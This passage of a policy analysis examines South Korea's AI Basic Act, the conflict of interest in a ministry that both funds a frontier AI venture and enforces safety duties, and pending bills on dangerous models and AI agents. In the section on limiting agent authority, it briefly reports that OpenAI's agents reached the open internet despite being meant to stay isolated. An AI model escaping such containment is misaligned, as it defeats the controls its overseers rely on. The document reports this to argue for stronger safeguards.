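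The ministry eliminated a large company, Naver Cloud, in the project's first evaluation in January 2026, but this is weak evidence of how it would treat a model that served the project's industrial purpose and failed a safety test. Naver Cloud's model used a component from a Chinese developer, and reliance on foreign technology defeats that purpose. The use of foreign modules and the fairness of the criteria had become controversial by the time of the evaluation, according to *AI에 나랏돈 10조…‘집행 성적표’가 관건* (김, 2026), which covers a National Assembly Budget Office review of AI spending.

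The second programme, the frontier AI venture, is far larger. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon wants models of 2 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, compared with 300 billion to 1 trillion in the sovereign project. He told the Assembly that the venture began in April 2026 because of Anthropic's Mythos and that talks with the finance authorities followed in May, Newspim reported. In July, President Lee Jae-myung told officials to prepare as if Korea would lose access to such models, according to Segye Ilbo.

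The ministry's budget proposal, described by 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, contains the main items:

- 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 chips of Nvidia's Vera Rubin class;
- 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data;
- 25 billion won for training specialists.

These add up to 4.675 trillion won, which is why the press puts the public cost at either 4.6 or 4.7 trillion. The ministry planned to channel the money through an independent fund, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry to inject $3.5 bil. to develop frontier AI model* (2026).

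At the parliamentary audit on 23 October 2026, Park Jeong-ha of the opposition People Power Party gave a much bigger total, describing a company with 16 trillion won in capital, about 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors. On those figures the state would supply about 31 percent. Park warned that the company could amount to a monopoly privilege for a particular group, and that raising the private share could put pressure on businesses. Bae replied that officials were still discussing whether to set up a special-purpose company or invest in some other way. He told another legislator that they had not settled the public share either, according to 이.

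The Assembly has since passed the ministry's 2027 budget. It includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Science Ministry sets 2027 budget at $22.5B with focus on AI transformation*. The newspaper doesn't name the venture, but the three items match those in the proposal.

The ministry first planned to give the work to the two finalists of the sovereign project, 서 (2026) reports in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. Bae said those firms receive about 1,000 chips each, and a jump to 10,000 or more would have looked like favouritism. The ministry therefore chose an open call for bidders and replaced the planned grant with an equity investment.

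This change makes the venture fairer to Korean companies but creates a bigger problem for supervision. The state has no money at stake after paying a grant, but its shares can lose value when a regulator announces a violation or forces a company to change its product. As an owner, the state would therefore gain from supervising the company leniently.

Bae is personally committed to the venture's success. *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"* (서, 2026) reports that he told the Assembly on 6 October that he had proposed the venture himself and that some of the minutes had not been written up. Later that month he said that the venture's failure could seriously affect the economy and that the government had to make it succeed. Before he became minister in 2025, he headed LG AI Research, one of the four teams in the sovereign project. None of this shows that he has favoured anyone, but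 a minister in that position would stand to lose by announcing that the venture's model was unsafe.

### Why Bae says Korea cannot slow down

Bae defended this policy most fully in a social media post on 16 September, four days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace. He argued that AI needs "speed responsibility" instead of speed control.

He first acknowledged that the worries were real. According to 박, he named the enormous investment race among leading companies, the way they obtain and use data, the unpredictable risks of high-impact AI, and disputes over distillation. But he wrote that Korea should not slow down, and that it had to move beyond language models to systems that interpret images and then to systems that act on those interpretations.

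His main argument was about South Korea's position. He said the gap between countries with frontier models and those without could spread from technology to industry, national security and future growth. A country already ahead can adjust its pace, he argued, but one catching up has to create new markets at the same time. The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026) quotes him as calling the two situations "an entirely different matter".

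Bae wrote that speed brings competitiveness, safety brings sustainability, and a country does not have to choose between them. iNews24 reports his conclusion that Korea should advance boldly in research and industry while putting effective controls on the risks. He also said technical and legal safeguards would have to advance faster. He listed preparations for the AI Basic Act among the policies he would pursue, alongside the sovereign models, a free public AI service, a security model and the frontier venture.

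The distinction between leaders and followers gives Bae a sound reason for not slowing down, but that reason weakens as Korea catches up. If Korea alone slowed down, the most dangerous models would still come from the United States and China, so the world would gain little safety and Korea would lose ground. A follower can also watch the leaders' accidents before it builds anything comparable. If the venture succeeds, however, Korea will be one of the countries whose pace matters, and Bae's reason will no longer apply to it.

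Strictly enforcing Article 32 would hardly slow Korea's AI development, because the article requires no approval before release. The wish to move quickly is therefore no reason for light supervision. The difficulty is that the ministry has no clear power to stop a release and has put its investigations on hold.

On 30 September Bae repeated the argument at a meeting of ministers. He named deepfakes, cyber threats and personal data breaches as dangers, according to OhmyNews. Cyber threats overlap with Article 32, but he did not mention loss of control.

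### What the AI Safety Institute can do

Korea's AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024, a month before the Assembly passed the Act. It researches AI risks and evaluation methods, works with foreign counterparts, and supports the safety of systems under Article 32. The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded body that also develops AI, hosts it. This arrangement gives the institute some distance from the ministry. However, Article 12, which later gave the institute a basis in law, allows the minister to operate a safety institute but doesn't require it, so the institute's future depends partly on the minister's support.

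Only six people at the institute carry out technical evaluations, against 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026). Its budget and computing resources are also well below those of its British, American and Japanese counterparts. The three countries may count staff differently, but that can't explain a more than thirtyfold gap with Britain.

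For 2027 the ministry planned 6.149 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure and 27.4 billion won for safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. The safety and trust money also covers work on deepfakes, ethics and impact assessments, so the institute can expect only part of it.

In 2024 the ratio of the performance budget to the safety budget was 36 to 1. The growth rates that 박 gives, 116 percent for performance and 36 percent for safety, imply a ratio of about 141 to 1 this year. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the neglect of safety, because chips cost far more than evaluators, and the planned purchase of 10,000 chips accounts for most of the performance budget. But one percent of the cost of that purchase would be 38.5 billion won, more than the entire safety budget.

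The figures came from Lee Ju-hee, a legislator from the ruling Democratic Party, so the criticism is not just an opposition tactic. At the audit on 6 October, she asked whether the ministry was pressing only the accelerator on AI, and the ministry promised a safety plan for December, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026).

The institute's head, Kim Myung-joo, described its work and limits to ZDNet Korea on 19 November 2026. It has evaluated the safety of models in the sovereign project and taken part in checks before Kakao and the National Assembly put AI into use. It has also worked with a Singaporean institute on how to evaluate agents. Kim gave no scores and named no faults, so his account does not show whether any of the state-funded models did badly.

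The institute cannot make a company hand over a model before release, and he said that companies do not give evaluators access just because the evaluators want it. He wants to get access through diplomacy and legislation. The institute also cannot permit or stop a release. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with it.

So far the institute has mostly examined models from Korean developers, several of which depend on the state for chips. The foreign models most likely to meet the three conditions are much harder for it to access. Bae admitted in October that Korea had no access to Mythos, the model that prompted the frontier venture.

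A legal right of access would help, but it would not be enough with six evaluators. Britain's institute has no statutory right to demand models either. It gets them through agreements with developers, who have more reason to cooperate with an institute that can find faults they have missed. Kim pointed out that testing an agent takes longer and uses more computation than checking its answers to set questions. He has asked the government for a test facility that companies would share, cut off from outside networks, and wants specialist private firms to do some evaluations.

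Kim also said that domestic evaluations must not add one more burden for companies. He was explaining why he wants other countries to accept Korean results, which is a sensible aim, and the results are useful in themselves because models behave differently in Korean and in English. Still, he was judging the work of the safety body he heads partly by the burden it puts on industry.

### How the conflict could affect decisions

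The obvious danger is that the ministry will be lenient towards projects it supports. Because the decree and the draft notice leave some terms undefined, officials could keep a state-backed model outside Article 32 by interpreting a few of them generously, without breaking any rule or having to defend a decision in public.

Under Article 32, foreign developers must report their models' risks and safeguards to a ministry that invests in one of their competitors. The Act penalizes leaks, but a developer may still worry about who reads its filing and submit as little as it can. If the ministry treated its own venture more leniently, foreign companies could also challenge a strict order more easily, and CCIA's complaint about unequal treatment would have better evidence.

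Other governments combine these roles too. The European Commission's AI Office supports the development of AI and enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the department that promotes the technology industry, though it does not issue fines. Korea would differ in having a large shareholding in a company subject to the rules, if the venture goes ahead as an equity investment.

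### What happened when nuclear safety left the science ministry

Korea has separated promotion from safety regulation before. Until 2011 the science ministry, then called the Ministry of Education, Science and Technology, both funded nuclear research and licensed reactors and regulated their safety. Another ministry oversaw the power industry, so in that respect the conflict of interest was milder than the one in AI today.

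The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, requires its members to effectively separate the nuclear regulator from bodies that promote nuclear energy. Korea was a member but did not separate the two for another fifteen years. The Fukushima disaster in March 2011 prompted the change. Japan's nuclear regulator had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and Korean legislators could see the same weakness at home. That summer they passed a law creating the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, which began work under the president in October.

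In February 2012 the Kori 1 reactor lost all power for twelve minutes, and the new commission did not notice because managers at the plant hid the incident for a month. Separating the regulator from the ministry had not given it better information. Article 32 has the same weakness because it relies on developers' own reports.

The commission was tougher a year later. In May 2013, after a tip-off, it found that suppliers had used forged test reports for safety cables. It ordered two reactors to shut down and kept another from restarting, shortly before the summer peak in electricity demand. A ministry responsible for growth would have found that decision harder, though nobody can know whether the old science ministry would have acted differently, since the forgery was flagrant and Fukushima had made officials more careful.

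The commission's independence also proved easy to reduce. In early 2013 the incoming government planned to put the commission under its new science ministry, the forerunner of today's Ministry of Science and ICT. After objections, it placed the commission under the prime minister instead, but lowered the chair from ministerial to vice-ministerial rank. The commission also still had ties to industry. In 2017 a Seoul court annulled the commission's decision to let the Wolsong 1 reactor keep operating, partly because two members with recent links to the operator should not have taken part.

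The nuclear case therefore supports a modest version of the conflict-of-interest argument. A separate regulator can make decisions that hurt the industry at a bad time, and it has no project of its own to protect. It still needs information, staff and members without ties to the companies. The nuclear commission also started with advantages that an AI regulator would lack, including an established technical institute, the power to withhold licences and a treaty requiring its independence.

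### The case for one ministry

Korea has few people who can evaluate a frontier model, and moving them into a new agency would not add to their number. The agency would spend its first year setting up offices, writing rules and recruiting, while the ministry's officials already understand the decree they wrote and talk to developers every week.

The ministry also knows things about the developers it funds that it can only estimate about foreign ones. Because it supplies their chips, it can check a team's reported training compute against that hardware. For the frontier venture, this would be a better check than any outside estimate of a closed American model's compute.

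Speed matters because AI rules may need changing every year. A single ministry can adjust a notice after one round of consultation, whereas two bodies would first have to agree. The ministry's record weakens this argument, though, because the safety notice is still a draft.

The best argument for keeping both roles in one ministry is that it gives the ministry influence over developers. The ministry can refuse chips to a developer that does not let the institute test its model, and that threat matters far more than a fine of 30 million won. The sovereign project shows how this could work, since the institute evaluated the project's models without any statutory right of access.

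However, that influence comes from the money, so the ministry would keep it if another body took over enforcement. The ministry could still make testing a condition of support, while officials with no stake in the result decided whether Article 32 applied and whether the developer had broken it. This arrangement would be somewhat less convenient for the ministry. The new body could be small, because only a few companies train models of this size.

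The Assembly would have to amend the Act to give another body the power to investigate and issue orders. The ministry can do part of this sooner. It has not yet settled the structure of the frontier venture, so it could write into the investment contract that the institute may test every model before release and publish the main results. Once private investors have put in 11 trillion won, they will also have a say in that clause.

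## Whether amendments since January 2026 have strengthened the duties

The Assembly would have to amend the AI Basic Act before another body could enforce Article 32. If the Act's emphasis on industry protects the frontier safety duties, legislators are likely to extend those duties as risks grow. If it weakens them, new laws are likely to mostly add support for industry. The changes that have taken effect match the second prediction, but the Assembly passed them before the Act was in force.

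### What changed on 21 July

The Assembly passed the latest amendment on 30 December 2025, and the government promulgated it on 20 January 2026, according to Shin & Kim. The parts on the presidential AI committee and support for specialists took effect with the Act on 22 January. The rest needed detailed rules in the enforcement decree and took effect on 21 July.

Since then, public bodies have had to consider AI products and services first when they buy. Another change requires policymakers to give a say to "AI-vulnerable groups", which the Act defines as people who have difficulty using AI products and services. The ministry's draft decree of May included jobseekers, farmers, fishers, women who had interrupted their careers and employees of smaller firms outside the Seoul region in these groups. The ministry reasoned that poor access to expensive, high-performance AI could widen social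 gaps. The definition concerns people who may miss out on AI, not people whom AI may harm.

The amendment's three new articles on industry cover help with the cost of using AI, support for AI research institutes, and research bodies that are to secure AI technology for Korea. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's official English list of articles (2026), Article 32 keeps its number and title, and its chapter has no new articles. The list shows only headings, so the wording could have changed slightly, but BSA's comments of August 2026 describe the same duties that the Assembly passed in 2024.

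On the day the remaining changes took effect, 이데일리 reviewed the Act's first six months. It reported that the Assembly was still working on laws to foster the industry, while companies worried about the criteria for high-impact AI. This is what one would expect if support measures pass easily and safety gets little attention. But when legislators voted in December 2025, the decree was not final and no company had yet had to comply with the duties, so legislators could not have been responding to experience with them or to the incidents of 2026.

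Calls to revisit the Act began before it took effect. Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a growing view that public debate on amendments should start at the same time as enforcement, because the Assembly had written the law before anyone fully understood how fast AI would develop or how each industry would use it. SBS reported that deputy minister Kim Kyeong-man promised at his January briefing that work on amendments would run alongside enforcement. The bills that followed are a better test of these predictions than the July changes.

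### Nine bills in six weeks

Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members of the Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act. 안 describes most of them.

| Lead sponsor | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun | Companies limit an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems | New duty |
| Lee Hoon-ki | The Act states that developers may use training data that is not personal data | Easier for companies |
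| Kim Woo-young | No label where AI only helped with simple editing, such as colour correction | Easier for companies |
| Chae Hyun-il | Public bodies review security before using AI, control its access to systems and prevent data leaks | New duty for public bodies |
| Ahn Cheol-soo | Developers add machine-readable marks and service companies add visible ones | Divides an existing duty |
| Jeon Jong-deok | AI that strongly influences job placement, task allocation or personnel decisions becomes high-impact AI | Wider duty |
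| Kim Sung-won | The state designates and manages high-risk AI models | New state power |

An eighth bill would add children and adolescents to the AI-vulnerable groups, which would require the state to prevent harm to them. That would give the term a second meaning, closer to its ordinary one.

More of these bills would add protections than remove them, which is some evidence against the view that the Act's emphasis on industry stifles interest in safety. None resembles the failed 2025 bill to delay the regulatory articles.

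But introducing a bill in Korea takes only ten members, and Kim Sung-won's bill has exactly ten sponsors. As of 7 August, seven of the nine bills were before the Assembly's science committee and two were still in the notice period, when the public can comment. Kim Sung-won's was four days old, so it was probably one of the two. There is no sign that either his bill or Kim Hyun's had passed by early December.

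### A power to designate dangerous models

Kim Sung-won's office said the power to designate models dangerous to national security or public safety would protect critical infrastructure and the public from cyber threats.

The bill would fill the largest gap in Article 32's coverage by letting the state designate dangerous models below the compute threshold. But a dangerous model above the threshold could fall under both sets of rules, and its developer might then have to assess the same risks twice, for two groups of officials and in two formats. The Assembly could avoid this by placing designated models under Article 32. Models would then become subject to the same duties either by exceeding the threshold or by being designated, as in the EU.

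No organisation seems to have published an objection to this bill, but several are foreseeable. A developer can calculate its compute before training but can't know in advance whether the state will designate its model. Officials would also need evidence of danger, and the AI Safety Institute has only six technical evaluators to provide it. If the science ministry made the designations, it might have to designate a model from the frontier venture it plans to invest in. An independent panel, or a duty to publish reasons, would reduce that conflict of interest.

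### Why the sponsors overlooked Article 32

Sponsors of Kim Sung-won's bill wrongly claim that current law has only general provisions on high-impact AI, but their complaint about inadequate safety management for high-risk models is defensible.

One possible cause is that the Korean terms for "high-performance AI" (고성능) and "high-impact AI" (고영향) differ by a single word, and the sponsors switch between them. According to 안, they begin their explanation with the threat from high-performance models, then criticise the law's rules on high-impact AI, and end by promising a system against cyber threats from "high-impact" AI, although the bill concerns "high-risk" models. They could easily have missed which term Article 32 covers.

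The ministry's own statements are a better explanation. In January officials said that the duty was for superintelligent AI and covered no existing system, so anyone who believed them would conclude that Article 32 did not apply to the models of 2026. By August the ministry had named no system that qualified and had not finished the safety notice, so the sponsors had little reason to change their minds.

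The sponsors also want the state to decide which models are dangerous and to manage them, as the bill proposes, whereas Article 32 requires developers to find and reduce risks. A sponsor could know the article well and still call it inadequate. The explanatory text would have been more persuasive if it had included this distinction.

### Setting limits on agents in advance

Kim Hyun's bill, which twelve members introduced on 25 June, instead regulates what an AI agent may do. For example, an AI travel agent could be allowed to read a customer's calendar and search for flights, but need the customer's approval before paying.

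Unlike Article 32, the bill's duty would apply regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. A start-up that builds an agent on an American model would have to comply, so the bill would affect many Korean firms and probably attract more opposition than Article 32 has. It would also cover the company that decides what the agent can do, which Article 32 largely does not.

At a seminar on 16 November covered by ZDNet Korea, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, said that if people check an agent's work only after it has finished, the damage may already have happened, but that there is little point in using an agent if they must approve every step. He therefore wanted companies to separate the actions that need prior approval from those the agent can take alone, which is close to what Kim Hyun proposes. He also wanted records that let investigators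 reconstruct an accident, and rules for cases in which a model was sound when its developer supplied it but became faulty after later training or an update. Ahn's account of the bill includes neither the records nor the rules.

Jeong was nevertheless wary of adding rules merely because someone expects a problem. He said legislators should first assess how much a rule would reduce the risk and what it would cost companies and society. That is reasonable for a duty on thousands of businesses, where officials can estimate both, but much harder to do for a rule aimed at a rare catastrophe, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the harm it would prevent.

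Limits on an agent's authority also work only if the agent cannot get around them. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the open internet when they were supposed to be isolated from one another. A written list of permissions would not have stopped them, so the bill's duty to manage the risks of outside connections matters more for frontier systems than its rule on authority.

Yoon Hye-sun, a law professor at Hanyang University, went further than the bill at a government strategy meeting on 25 November. She argued that checks before a product's release are not enough for AI that acts on its own, according to OhmyNews. She proposed graded licences for individual researchers, who could then work within the limits of their licence without separate approval for each experiment or product. She also proposed that AI providers carry insurance to compensate victims. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon promised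 to keep looking for long-term measures and reflect them in policy, but announced no amendment.

### Replacing compute with risk

The most direct threat to Article 32's present wording, and perhaps the best chance of improving it, comes from the ministry. When its study group first met on 25 March 2026, the ministry listed five changes that would need an amendment to the Act, according to ZDNet Korea:

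- define "deployers", companies that put another firm's AI to use;
- limit the rules on deepfakes to content depicting people;
- base the safety duty on actual risk instead of cumulative compute;
- narrow the definition of high-impact AI and register such systems in a government database;
- require the publication of impact assessments for AI in the public sector.

These were examples drawn from comments on the decree, and the ministry had not decided on any of them. Industry had long asked for several. But ZDNet Korea's reason for the third item is that the compute threshold covers too little. The ministry had said that no Korean company was covered in practice, so people had come to agree that the standard needed redesigning to be effective.

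Whether a risk standard would strengthen the duty depends on who applies it. If the Assembly replaced the compute test with a risk standard applied by officials, Article 32 would cover efficient but dangerous models for the first time. If developers applied the standard themselves, the article would lose its only measurable condition. Outsiders can estimate a model's compute, but they cannot tell from public data how its developer rated its dangers. The Assembly could preserve the measurable condition by keeping the threshold and adding a power to designate models below it. Kim Sung-won's bill already includes one of these two elements.

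The study group has more than 40 experts in three divisions, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. Each division was to draft proposals by June. The ministry planned to merge them in the third quarter and take the result to the presidential AI committee in the fourth. The committee's meeting on 6 November dealt with three other items, so by early December the ministry was close to its deadline.

The revision seems likely to emphasize competitiveness and innovation. Kim Kyeong-man said in March that he wanted the group's work to make the Act a foundation for national competitiveness. On 16 November, a ZDNet Korea headline summarized the government's position as supplementing the Act so that it supports innovation by companies. The headline suggests that the government is presenting the revision mainly as help for business, but it doesn't describe the revision's content, so it is weak evidence about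 Article 32.

Some ministry officials are also cautious about any new duty. Choi Woo-seok, who heads the ministry's division for AI safety and trust, told an Assembly forum in March that rules need careful design because they are hard to undo, according to ZDNet Korea. He asked whether new provisions belong in the AI Basic Act or in laws on particular fields such as education and medicine. That question makes sense for AI in schools, but no such field has a law that could take over the rules for frontier models.

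### The framework of 6 November

The presidential AI committee partly answered Choi's question by adopting a common framework for AI legislation. Members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI by 19 October, about 29 months into the term, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four-year term. That was about 4.7 times the previous monthly rate, and the government wanted to prevent overlapping rules, according to 세계일보.

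The committee sorted 274 of those bills into four groups, according to OhmyNews: 67 on AI development, 90 on adopting AI in industry and public services, 15 on safety and trust, and 102 on preventing misuse. Bills on development and adoption outnumbered those on safety and trust by more than ten to one. The 102 misuse bills show that legislators are willing to restrict AI when the harm is familiar, but Article 32 addresses less familiar dangers, and only some of the 15 bills on safety and trust can concern them.

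*AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) gives the fullest account of the framework's four principles. Under them, ministries should amend existing laws before proposing new ones, but write separate laws for defence and national security. Rules for companies should clarify existing standards instead of adding duties. If AI misuse creates a real risk to life, physical safety or basic rights that existing law can't easily deal with, however, the government should legislate quickly.

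Applied to the proposals above, the principles would work roughly as follows.

| Principle | Kim Sung-won's bill | Kim Hyun's bill | Risk instead of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend existing law first | In favour | In favour | In favour |
| Separate laws for defence and security | Could move it out of the Act | No effect | No effect |
| Clarify, don't add duties | Against | Against | Depends on how clear the new test is |
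| Act quickly on real risks | In favour, if the sponsors can show a gap in the law | The same | Helps if efficient models prove dangerous |

Moving Kim Sung-won's bill to a separate security law would be a mistake. The Act excludes AI meant only for defence or national security, such as a military targeting system, but the bill covers models that companies sell to the public and that could also endanger security.

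The fast route for real risks covers less than it seems to. 김 describes a risk that has become reality, while OhmyNews describes one that officials have confirmed. A laboratory test showing that a model can attack a power grid would confirm a risk, but under 김's stricter wording the government might wait for an attack. The government must also find a clear gap in the law, and officials could answer that Article 32 already covers powerful models, so a light safety duty could delay a stronger one. Advocates of new rules would do better to explain what Article 32 leaves out than to claim, as the sponsors of Kim Sung-won's bill did, that no such rule exists.

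According to 김, the committee left room for a separate law on subjects such as AI data centres, where fast legislation would help Korea compete. Industry therefore has an easier route to new legislation, because expected benefits can justify it, while a new safety duty generally has to wait until a risk becomes real. This is the clearest support for the weakening view in the framework.

The framework could also help Article 32 by making the AI Basic Act the first place to look when legislators want to regulate dangerous models, so another ministry is less likely to create rival rules. Committee vice-chair Ha Jung-woo said he wanted companies to be able to predict the law and the public to feel safe, as 조 reported. The framework does not bind the Assembly, but ministries are to use it when they draft laws, and the committee will check whether they do.

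### Ten tasks by June 2027

At the same meeting, the committee set up seven task forces, including one on superintelligence that reports directly to Ha. By June 2027 it is to identify ten additions to the national AI action plan, which the government adopted in February 2026. The other six cover areas including young people, training data and domestic chips. The one on cyber resilience is to prepare at least three scenarios for failures in AI data centres by March.

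The action plan's summary lists twelve strategic areas, including computing infrastructure, AI models, regulatory innovation, defence and culture, but none has safety in its title. The superintelligence task force could fill that gap. Ryu justified Article 32 as preparation for superintelligence, so the task force would be the obvious group to examine whether developers' own assessments would be enough if such a system appeared.

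Its assignment is to prepare Korea for an age of superintelligence, which could mean jobs, research and industrial strategy as easily as control of AI. At the meeting, the finance minister, Lee Hyoung-il, listed AI safety, financial markets and inequality as three effects that needed more attention, while Bae spoke of quickly obtaining world-class AI.

The task force will produce additions to a plan, and a plan cannot impose duties on companies. Even if one of the ten called for a stricter Article 32, the ministry would still have to draft a bill and the Assembly would have to pass it. This route is very unlikely to produce a stronger duty before the second half of 2027, at least five months after the minimum grace period ends.
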